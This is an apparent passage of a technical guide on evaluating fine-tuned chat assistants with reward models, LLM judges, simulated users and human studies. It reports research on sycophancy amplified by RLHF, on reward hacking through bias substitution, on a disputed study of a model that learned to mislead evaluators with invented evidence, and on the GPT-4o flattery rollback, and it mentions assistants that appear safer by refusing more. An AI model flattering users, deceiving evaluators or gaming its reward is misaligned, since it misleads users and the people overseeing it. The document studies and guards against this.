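| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, strongly favoured long solutions but could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length. The four newer reward models penalised length, and their accuracy fell by 7.5 to 25 points. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long replies, and seem to have overcorrected. A correct answer may deserve a lower score for padding, but it should not score below a wrong answer. A current reward model may therefore favour the terser of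 two copies.

A simple correlation between scores and lengths would have given a different impression, because it was positive for all five reward models across the replies in RewardBench 2, from 0.27 to 0.61. Longer replies may be better in this benchmark, and prompts that need long answers may have higher score offsets. Among 64 replies to the same prompt, the correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value.

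### Comparing A and B at similar lengths

Suppose the reward model scores A's reply higher on 64% of 1,000 prompts, and A's replies are usually longer. The developer groups the pairs by relative length, counting replies within 10% of each other as similar in length.

| Relative length | Pairs | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A's reply is longer | 600 | 75% |
| Similar length | 300 | 52% |
| B's reply is longer | 100 | 34% |
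| All pairs | 1,000 | 64% |

This method is called stratification. Among replies of similar length, A's lead almost disappears, and the 95% interval for those 300 pairs runs from 46% to 58%. Most of the 14-point lead is therefore associated with extra length. However, the 300 prompts may not be typical, since they could include many simple questions that both copies answer in one line.

Regression adjustment uses all the pairs. Let $\ell_i$ be 1 if A's reply to prompt $i$ is longer, 0 if the lengths are similar and −1 if B's is longer. (The logarithm of the length ratio would be a finer measure.) The developer fits

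$$P(\text{A wins on prompt } i)=\sigma(\alpha+\gamma\,\ell_i).$$

The slope $\gamma$ measures how strongly length is associated with winning, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ estimates A's win rate at equal length. These counts give $\alpha\approx0.15$ and $\gamma\approx0.93$, so the adjusted win rate is 54%, with an interval from 50% to 58%. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate made this kind of adjustment well known in 2024. It estimates how often an assistant would win if its replies were as long as the other assistant's.

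Adjusting for length can also discount real improvements. If A's training dialogues taught it to include a warning or a step that B leaves out, the extra words make its replies better, but the adjusted score estimates how A would do with shorter replies that it doesn't write.

Penalizing length can raise an assistant's length-controlled win rate while lowering its ordinary win rate. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, used a small reward model to choose training replies for Llama 3 8B, with and without a length penalty. The penalty made the trained assistant's replies 28% shorter. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 44.5% and lowered the ordinary win rate from 47.5% to 40.2%. Neither win rate measures whether the omitted text was useful.

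The developer can fit the same regression to human choices on a sample of the pairs. If people's slope were 0.5 instead of 0.93, the formula would give A a win rate of about 60%, assuming that length is the evaluator's only bias. The weighted correction described earlier doesn't require this assumption and gives a better final estimate from the same labels, but the regression helps explain why the evaluator erred.

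### Format

In the rewriting tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, evaluators preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people mostly did too. The reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of these pairs, the lowest rate for any feature, but on more than half the pairs that tested jargon or vague claims. If an assistant wins because of its lists, people would probably choose it as well, but a win that comes from jargon is much more suspect.

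A generator tends to format its answers the same way throughout a dataset, so the assistant gets many chances to learn the pattern. Li and colleagues found that removing formatting from replies reduced preference leakage for LLM judges, which suggests that format is one of the habits the assistant picks up from the generator.

To test for format bias, the developer can strip the bold, heading and bullet markers from both copies' replies and score them again. A short script is safer than a rewrite by a language model, because it adds no new style. The developer should leave out prompts that call for tables or code, because those replies need their layout.

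### Confidence

Annotators often can't check whether an answer is true, so they may mistake a confident tone for knowledge. A reward model trained on their choices can learn to penalise phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure", even when the doubt is justified.

Synthetic dialogue may contain more hedging than human conversation in some settings. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports significantly more uncertainty language in synthetic conversations than in real ones, probably because the simulated patients hedged. If the developer masks the user's turns during fine-tuning, the assistant doesn't learn to write those hedges. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) finds that language models rely more than people do on strategies that avoid imposing on the listener, a category that includes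 hedging and indirectness. A polite "you might want to" doesn't indicate doubt about a fact, so the developer should count such phrases separately from admissions of uncertainty.

Fein and colleagues tested reward models by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. When they added the phrase to the correct answer but not the wrong one, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9.4 points for DeBERTa and between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the newer models.

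A reward model should also prefer a wrong answer with a hedge to the same answer without one. On the mathematics questions, the four newer models preferred the hedged answer less than 6% of the time. If copy A hedges when it is likely to be wrong and copy B does not, such an evaluator will usually favour B.

The researchers also added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers. They checked whether the reward model gave its top score to a higher confidence level on questions it could answer correctly itself. The rank correlation was 0.35 at best and close to zero for DeBERTa, so the reward models had only a limited ability to match stated confidence to their own accuracy.

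To see whether this bias affects A and B, the developer can delete the admissions of uncertainty from both copies' replies and rescore the replies. If A gains several points, its caution had been reducing its wins. People should decide whether the caution was warranted, and it is easiest to start with questions that have known answers.

### Agreement with the user

Agreement with the user is harder to judge than length or format because it is often correct. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest. They then added a user's suggested answer to the prompt and checked whether the model now scored that suggestion highest.

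| Reward model | Sides with a user who is wrong | Sides with a user who is right |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Each reward model had picked the right answer without the user's suggestion, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the errors in the first column. Even the best of the five sided with a mistaken user almost a quarter of the time. These are short factual questions, and flattery or soft agreement in open-ended chat may be even harder to detect.

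LLM judges can be biased in the same way. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the judges preferred the more sycophantic version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about half. The reward models came much closer to the human rate.

Synthetic dialogue could make an assistant more or less sycophantic. Liu, Yun and colleagues found that simulated users gave far more positive feedback than real ones and caused less friction. Such conversations include few users who insist on a mistake, so they give the assistant few examples of either maintaining a correct answer or giving in.

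### From annotators' bias to sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace the path from annotators' choices to the assistant's behaviour. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, so that some replies agree with it and others correct it. Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one can create a reward gap between the two groups. Let $P$ be the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing reply in such a pair. If a Bradley–Terry reward model fits the choices perfectly, agreement has an average advantage of

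$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P}{1-P}\right].$$

This gap can be negative even when annotators prefer agreement more than half the time. Suppose $P$ is 0.6 for nine pairs in ten and 0.01 for the tenth, where the agreeing reply is dangerous. Annotators then choose agreement 54% of the time, but their strong preference against the dangerous reply outweighs their mild preference for agreement in the other pairs. The result is $\Delta=0.9\times0.41-0.1\times4.60=-0.09$, so the reward slightly favours correction.

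Training can turn a positive gap into a marked change in behaviour. In the idealised form of reinforcement learning that the researchers analyse, training multiplies the probability of each reply by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time and every agreeing reply scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one. With $\beta=2$, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of 2.7, from 0.25 to 0.68, and the rate of agreement rises to 40%. A model that never agreed with the false belief would not start doing so, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

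Shapira and colleagues also measured how common such gaps are. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

Next, they selected the best of N replies from an ordinary assistant. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts with a positive gap and less common on the others. If the developer selected copy A's dialogues with a reward model, A may have learned to agree too readily, and another evaluator trained on judgments from annotators with the same tastes could reward it for that.

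The researchers conjecture that the bias is stronger when people judge replies to their own prompts, because they may hold the misconception themselves. This is untested, but it is a reason to check reward models trained on users' votes especially carefully. The researchers also derive, but do not test, the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable GPT-4o update, which showed that the problem can reach a released product.

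The developer should test the copies as well as the evaluator, by asking the same questions with and without a user's opinion and counting how often each copy changes its answer. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar comparison into a training reward. An LLM judge scores each reply on many separate criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. To score sycophancy, the judge compares the reply with new replies to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. The fitted weights rewarded sycophancy. After the researchers penalised it instead, the trained models became much less sensitive to users' opinions, including on topics absent from training.

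### What a linear correction can remove

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases from the reward models without retraining them. Their correction works on the network's internal state $h$ just before the last layer. For length, they average the states for long solutions, subtract the average for short ones and scale the result to get a direction $p$ of length 1. They then remove the part of every state that lies along that direction:

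$$h'=h-(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

In the mathematics test, this method brought accuracy on long and short solutions much closer together for four of the five reward models. The fifth, the Llama-based Skywork model, improved slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. The method also reduced the average penalty for hedging from 22.6 points to about zero and, less consistently, reduced a preference for answers in certain positions in a list. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by no more than 0.8 points.

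The correction did not solve sycophancy, because it could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other trade-offs. Agreement is useful evidence when the user is right, so removing its direction from the internal state removes that evidence too. The researchers think the reward models' sensitivity to particular models' writing styles is similarly hard to fix with a simple correction.

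Another option is to retrain the model with added pairs in which the exaggerated version is always the rejected one. When Bharadwaj and colleagues did this, average disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

### When one correction exposes another bias

After a developer removes one bias, training often exploits a related one, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama assistant by reinforcement learning with a Skywork reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward for every token. They did four runs at each of three penalty strengths, including zero.

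| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the replies as intended, but the assistant became more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the penalty a success. Runs without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. Hedging adds words and reward models score it lower, so training with a length penalty discourages it in two ways. The rate at which the assistant changed its answers to suit the user did not change significantly.

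Length can also be linked to agreement with the user. The researchers analysed 14,375 replies by eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the poster were 125 characters shorter on average, after allowing for the model and the prompt. A correction that favours short replies could therefore also favour endorsement.

Correcting only one bias can also distort a comparison of finished assistants. Suppose assistant A's replies are longer and more cautious than assistant B's, and the evaluator wrongly adds 0.4 to A's score for length and subtracts 0.4 for caution. These errors cancel, but if the developer corrects only the length bias, A's score will be 0.4 too low relative to B's.

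The usual checks can miss such failures. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that estimates the effect of length by regression and subtracts it from the reward. Across all replies, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among replies to the same prompt in AlpacaEval, the four newer reward models favoured shorter replies after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. The developer compares A and B within prompts, and so should check the bias there. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution.

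### Two newer corrections

Shinoda and colleagues apply their correction inside the network as it scores replies. Their method, CIRM, identifies neurons whose activity tracks one of five surface features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and overlap with the words of the prompt. It then holds those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median activity, so that their activity no longer varies between replies.

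The researchers compared CIRM with two corrections for length on RM-Bench, a test with separate sets of pairs in which the more elaborately styled reply is right (easy) or wrong (hard). These are the results for FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3:

| Correction | Styled reply is right | Styled reply is wrong | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty on length | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
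| Length effect removed by regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The regression method that Lamparth and colleagues re-tested overcorrected. The reward model had been 39 points more accurate when the styled reply was right than when it was wrong, and after the correction it was about 20 points more accurate when the styled reply was wrong. CIRM did not overcorrect, but mostly because it barely changed the model's choices; it altered fewer than 0.1% of the model's neurons. In GRM, a smaller reward model, it altered about 1.7% of the neurons, and accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% on the hard pairs and fell by half a point on the easy ones. Assistants trained on preferences from the corrected reward models did somewhat better on AlpacaEval in most cases, but their replies were not much shorter.

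*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the weights of the reward model's last layer. The linear correction above is similar, because if the score is $w\cdot h$ plus a constant, removing the direction $p$ from the state $h$ has the same effect as replacing $w$ with $w-(w\cdot p)\,p$.

BiasReducer adds a way to choose the directions and the strength of each change. It uses preference pairs and controlled rewrites to learn a direction for each of several named habits, including length, formatting, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. For each habit, it chooses the edit that changes scores most without reducing accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a set amount. Given a new dataset, which needs no preference labels, it ranks the habits by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores, then applies the top-ranked edits.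 With about 100 examples from each part of a dataset, it made the same choice as with the full data in 89% of trials.

BiasReducer raised the average accuracy of five reward models on RM-Bench's hard pairs from 52.5% to 60.8%. It also raised accuracy from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict, a set of human choices that go against style, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. It beat two methods that further train the reward model. No study has compared it with CIRM on the same reward models, but its effect on RM-Bench's hard pairs is clearly larger. These benchmarks concentrate on cases where a superficial feature misleads the evaluator, so the gains don't show how often the edited model would underrate a long reply that deserves to win.

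Liu, Miao and colleagues also trained two assistants by reinforcement learning, using one of the reward models before and after editing. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies. With the original rewards, the replies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 assistant grew from 274 to 331 words. With the edited rewards, they averaged 285 words, and the judge rated them better and less sycophantic. The other assistant, a Llama model, also gave shorter and less sycophantic replies with the edited rewards, at about the same quality. Unlike most tests, this one tracked more than one habit after training, but its main results do not include stated confidence, which got worse in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

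If the developer uses BiasReducer to compare A and B, they should check its choice of edits carefully, because it selects habits that strongly influence the scores, whether or not they deserve to. If A's replies are longer because they are more complete, BiasReducer may treat that advantage as a bias. The developer should settle on the edits before seeing which copy wins, and report A's win rate with and without them. If the winner changes, people should compare the replies in the pairs where the original and edited reward models disagree.

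## What the scores say about helpfulness to real users

Copy A may keep its lead through all these checks, and people may also prefer its replies to copy B's. This would show that A's replies win comparisons, but not that A is more useful, because users hold whole conversations, want different things from them and often can't tell whether an answer is true.

### Training with simulated users, testing with real ones

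Suh and colleagues measured how far score gains carry over to real users. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in conversation with a user simulator, and varied only the simulator. Two LLM judges, rather than a trained reward model, provided the reward by each scoring the finished conversation from 0 to 10.

All four simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. One, called the fitted simulator here, was trained on real users' messages in WildChat. The other three were role-players, prompted only to act as a user. The simplest role-player made up the user's whole side of the conversation from a stated goal. Another continued from a real user's first message, and the third followed a persona, such as an impatient user.

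The human study included only one assistant trained with a role-player, and it used the simplest role-player, so that assistant's scores are the ones to compare with the human results. The table gives the average reward in new test conversations, rescaled to a 0–100 range.

| Who plays the user in the test | Starting assistant | Trained with the simplest role-player | Trained with the fitted simulator |
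|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fitted simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fitted simulator, from other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants score almost the same when the simplest role-player plays the user, and differ only when a fitted simulator does. A developer who trained and tested with the role-player would have seen a gain of 20 points and no sign that anything was missing.

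The researchers randomly gave each of the 283 participants a type of writing task, such as a blog post or a personal statement. Participants picked a topic from a list and worked on it for at least five turns. At every turn they saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, chose one and continued from it. They made at least 450 choices between each pair of assistants. The researchers also used WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations. Three other LLM judges checked each WildBench reply against a list of requirements for that task.

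| Comparison | Win rate on WildBench | Win rate with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Role-player's assistant against the starting one | 55.4% | 50.6% (46.5–54.9%) |
| Fitted simulator's assistant against the starting one | 68.4% | 58.1% (54.3–61.8%) |
| Fitted simulator's assistant against the role-player's | 63.9% | 57.3% (53.4–61.1%) |

So a 20-point gain in reward came with no detectable gain among people. Testing with the fitted simulator would have ranked the two trained assistants correctly, but it would still have shown the role-player's assistant 12 points ahead of the starting one, a lead not found among people. One likely reason is that the same judges supplied the training reward and gave these marks. WildBench, with different judges, showed a much smaller lead. Participants often found the role-player's assistant thorough and well structured but stiff and full of bullet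 points, and the training judges may have rewarded this style more than people did.

The assistants trained with the other two role-players might have done better with people, since they beat the starting assistant on 59.9% and 61.3% of WildBench tasks. Using a larger and newer model as the role-player brought no significant improvement, but increasing the fitted simulator from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate over the starting one from 67.9% to 75.0%.

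The human results cover English writing tasks and one small assistant, and the intervals don't account for variation between training runs. A newer paper, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller benefit from fitted simulators. It used 4-billion-parameter simulators to train a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant. With an LLM judge supplying the reward, the share of WildBench requirements the assistant met rose from 28.8% to 39.8% with a role-player and to 40.6% with a fitted simulator. The comparable figures from Suh and colleagues, for simulators that continue from a real first message, are 56.6% and 61.5%. The size of the simulators may explain the difference, but Naous and colleagues didn't test their assistants with people, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

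### How well simulated users reproduce human ratings

A developer who can't recruit 283 people might test the finished copies with simulated users instead. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested this substitute in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine language models on maths problems or documents. The conversations lasted more than 20 minutes on average, and the people then rated the assistant. The researchers next had GPT-4o simulate the user in conversations with the same assistants and, in a separate role, rate each assistant.

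When the simulator was told only to act as the user, the correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. The simulated students also wrote too much, about 90 words per message compared with 16 for real students. When the researchers gave the simulator a profile of each real user, including message length, feedback style and prior knowledge, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5 to $7 for a real one.

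Part of the remaining gap comes from the rater. GPT-4o's ratings of real people's conversations correlated with those people's own ratings at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents. Replacing the people with simulated users therefore reduced agreement only a little in tutoring but rather more in document writing, where users bring their own facts and tastes.

These figures may overstate how well the method works. GPT-4o extracted each profile from the same conversation whose rating the simulation was supposed to reproduce, and a user's style of feedback may reflect how well that assistant was doing. The correlations are also for averages over groups of about 17 conversations. When Naous and colleagues had much smaller models rate individual conversations, the correlation with the users' ratings was between 0.24 and 0.40. Averages matter more for comparing copies A and B, but the nine assistants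 weren't all close in quality. In document writing, people rated seven of them about the same and only the two Phi-3 models clearly lower, so the 0.70 is little evidence that a simulator can separate two similar assistants.

### Preferred but no more accurate

Even a well-measured preference covers only part of helpfulness. On WildBench, the assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with the fitted simulator improved most on clarity, detail and neutrality, but its numerical accuracy and code correctness did not change significantly. People had good reason to prefer it for writing, but not to consider it more accurate.

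Reward models have been weak at recognising correct answers when the wrong ones look just as good. For *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), researchers had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept those it got right only some of the time. This gave 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in the same style, somewhat like the replies of two copies of one base model. Five leading reward models of the time chose the correct answer in 59% to 64% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On programming questions, four of the five were right exactly half the time.

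As an LLM judge, GPT-4o scored 57% with the better of two prompts, and o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored 81%. The comparison slightly favours the reward models, because a judge had to choose the same answer in both orders to get credit. Newer reward models do better on easier material, but even in Fein and colleagues' school mathematics test they got 15% to 25% of the pairs wrong. Errors at that rate can hide a modest difference in accuracy between A and B. For questions with known answers, marking the answers is cheaper and better for the developer.

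### When people approve of wrong answers

Human choices don't fix this problem if people can't check the answers either. For example, if an assistant answers half of its questions correctly, and users accept 80% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones, they accept 62.5% overall. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that users accept 70% of them, overall acceptance rises to 75% even though half of the answers are still wrong.

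In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argue for its answers. One version learned from a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right. After training, their approval rate rose by 9.4 percentage points, while the model's accuracy barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 70.2% of the answers, up from 46.7%. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often in its arguments.

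A programming experiment gave similar results, but its reward was whether a program passed two easy tests, with no reward model.

Other researchers have since cast serious doubt on these findings. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the experiments showed this happening under ordinary training. The jump from 46.7% to 70.2% therefore shouldn't be used to estimate the danger for copy A.

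Even before the disputed reinforcement learning, the evaluators misjudged about 41% of the answers, although they were experienced readers and earned a bonus for being right. A win rate from people who have a few minutes and can't look things up is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Whether or not training makes assistants more persuasive, the remedy is to measure approval and correctness separately, on the same questions if possible, and to check how often people accept wrong answers from each copy of the assistant.

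### Whose preferences the score represents

A reward model also predicts the choices of the people who labelled its training data, whose preferences may differ from those of the assistant's users. In an invented example, 80% of experts prefer copy A, which is brief and technical, but only 30% of beginners do. If 70% of the annotators were experts and the rest beginners, a perfectly accurate reward model would give A a win rate of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65%. If only 30% of the product's users are experts, 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 45% of users prefer A, so the reward model picks the wrong copy for the product.

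*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well reward models handle individual users' wishes. It uses 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and with a list of what that user wanted from the answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply that covered the list and one that avoided it. Human annotators rated the replies that covered the list about 4.9 out of 5 for factual accuracy and the others between 4.5 and 4.7. For how well the replies covered the list, the scores were about 4.9 and 1.5.

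Six ordinary reward models chose the reply that suited the user in 48% to 75% of pairs, depending on the model and subject. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, scored between 67% and 72%. Gemini 3 Flash, used as an LLM judge, did best, scoring at most 75.9%.

Not all of these errors are failures of judgement, because the evaluators saw the question and the replies but nothing about the user. They could do better than chance only because some personal wishes are also common ones and the rejected replies were slightly worse in general. An ordinary comparison of A and B also leaves out information about the user. Accuracy fell when the user's past questions were added to the input, which is a kind of input reward models aren't trained on. It recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when a separate model first turned those questions into a short list of the user's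 likely wishes.

The developer can account for much of the differences between users' preferences without a personalised reward model. If the human comparisons record who each person is and what they were trying to do, the developer can report the win rate of copy A of the assistant for each group and weight the groups by their share of actual users. An overall win rate of 50% may mean that nobody cares which copy they get, or that half the users strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B.

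### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the update had made the model too sycophantic. The company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. This was an early assessment, and the company published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

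Before release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the new model generally looked good. A small group of users tried it in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests that could have delayed the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

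These ratings came from real users of the product, so they were better evidence of preference than most developers will ever have. But they didn't measure whether the update was good for those users. A person who gets support for a rash plan may press thumbs-up and regret the plan a month later, and neither the rating nor a reward model trained on such ratings reflects that regret.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let problems such as deception or a change in personality block a release even when A/B tests look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company acknowledged that a single default personality can't suit the preferences of 500 million weekly users. Copies A and B will usually have far fewer users, but hands-on testing matters for them too. If someone who has spent an afternoon with A says that it agrees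 with everything, that is a reason to run the test with and without a user's opinion, however high A's win rate is.

### Screening with scores, deciding with people

Automatic scores can still be useful. The best reward model in *JuStRank* ranked about 91% of pairs of chat systems in the same order as Chatbot Arena's voters did. In the study by Suh and colleagues, WildBench ranked the three assistants in the same order as people did but exaggerated the gaps between them, much as many evaluators do.

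Screening with automatic scores also greatly reduces the number of participants needed. With ten candidate datasets, comparing each trained assistant with the starting model would take at least 900 participants at the scale of that study, which used at least 90 people per pair. If automatic scores first reduce the ten to two, the minimum falls to 180. For this to work, the best candidate has to be among the two, or however many the developer can test, but the scores don't have to rank it first.

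Screening fails when the evaluator gives low scores to the behavior that makes a candidate better. A dataset that trains an assistant to ask clarifying questions or admit doubt may rank near the bottom because of those behaviors. It makes sense to read some replies from every candidate before dropping any, and to keep one that scores poorly but shows behavior the developer meant to teach.

Chen, Papangelis and colleagues (2023), in *PLACES*, fine-tuned three copies of BlenderBot, a small chatbot, on equal amounts of data. Two copies were each trained on a different dataset of conversations written by people, and the third was trained on synthetic conversations. People then chatted with each copy and rated it on seven qualities. The only significant difference was that the copy trained on Topical Chat, one of the human datasets, was rated more interesting.

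The same study shows why it's worth testing the assistant itself. People who read the dialogues rated the synthetic ones significantly more interesting than those in DailyDialog, the other human dataset, by 4.13 to 3.44. But the chatbots trained on the two datasets scored 3.30 and 3.35, respectively, so the more interesting dialogues did not produce a chatbot that people found more interesting to talk to.

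### Finishing tasks

Ratings of a chatbot's conversation don't show whether its users achieved their goals. Dou and colleagues measured both, using simulated students working on 50 maths problems. Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got nearly the same rating as tutors, 8.74 and 8.70 out of 10, but the student ended with the right answer 70% of the time with Claude 4 Sonnet and 90% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

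Measuring outcomes with real people takes a large sample because people differ so much. In 35% of 34 pairs of real students who worked on the same problem with the same assistant, only one student reached the right answer. If 60% of assistant A's users and 50% of assistant B's would finish a task, the developer needs about 385 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This probably explains why such studies are rare. A developer who can't run one should report only that people preferred A.

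A claim that an assistant is safer also needs its own evidence, and it means little unless the developer specifies the harm. Before the GPT-4o update, the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, so a good result was not evidence that the assistant would avoid harming trusting users. An assistant can also look safer because it refuses more often.

The table lists what each claim about A requires. A claim about the dialogues, and not just about these two copies, also requires repeated training runs.

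| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the report should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| This evaluator prefers A | Scores for both copies' replies to the same new prompts | The evaluator and its version, any link to the dialogues or the training, the source and number of prompts, and the win rate with its interval |
| People prefer A | Choices by people who don't know which copy is which, with the order randomised | Who they were, whether the tasks were their own, how much time they had, the number of choices, and results for each main group of users |
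| A helps people finish tasks | Random assignment of people to A or B, and a measure of success that doesn't rely on their ratings | The tasks, the definition of success, the time taken, how many people gave up, and whether any users were simulated |
| A is more accurate | Questions with known answers, or experts with enough time and access to sources | Each copy's accuracy by subject, how often it declined to answer, and who or what marked the answers |
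| A is safer | Tests for named harms, including long conversations with trusting users, and a check for needless refusals | Which harms the tests covered and left out, each copy's failure and refusal rates, and any concerns from hands-on testing |
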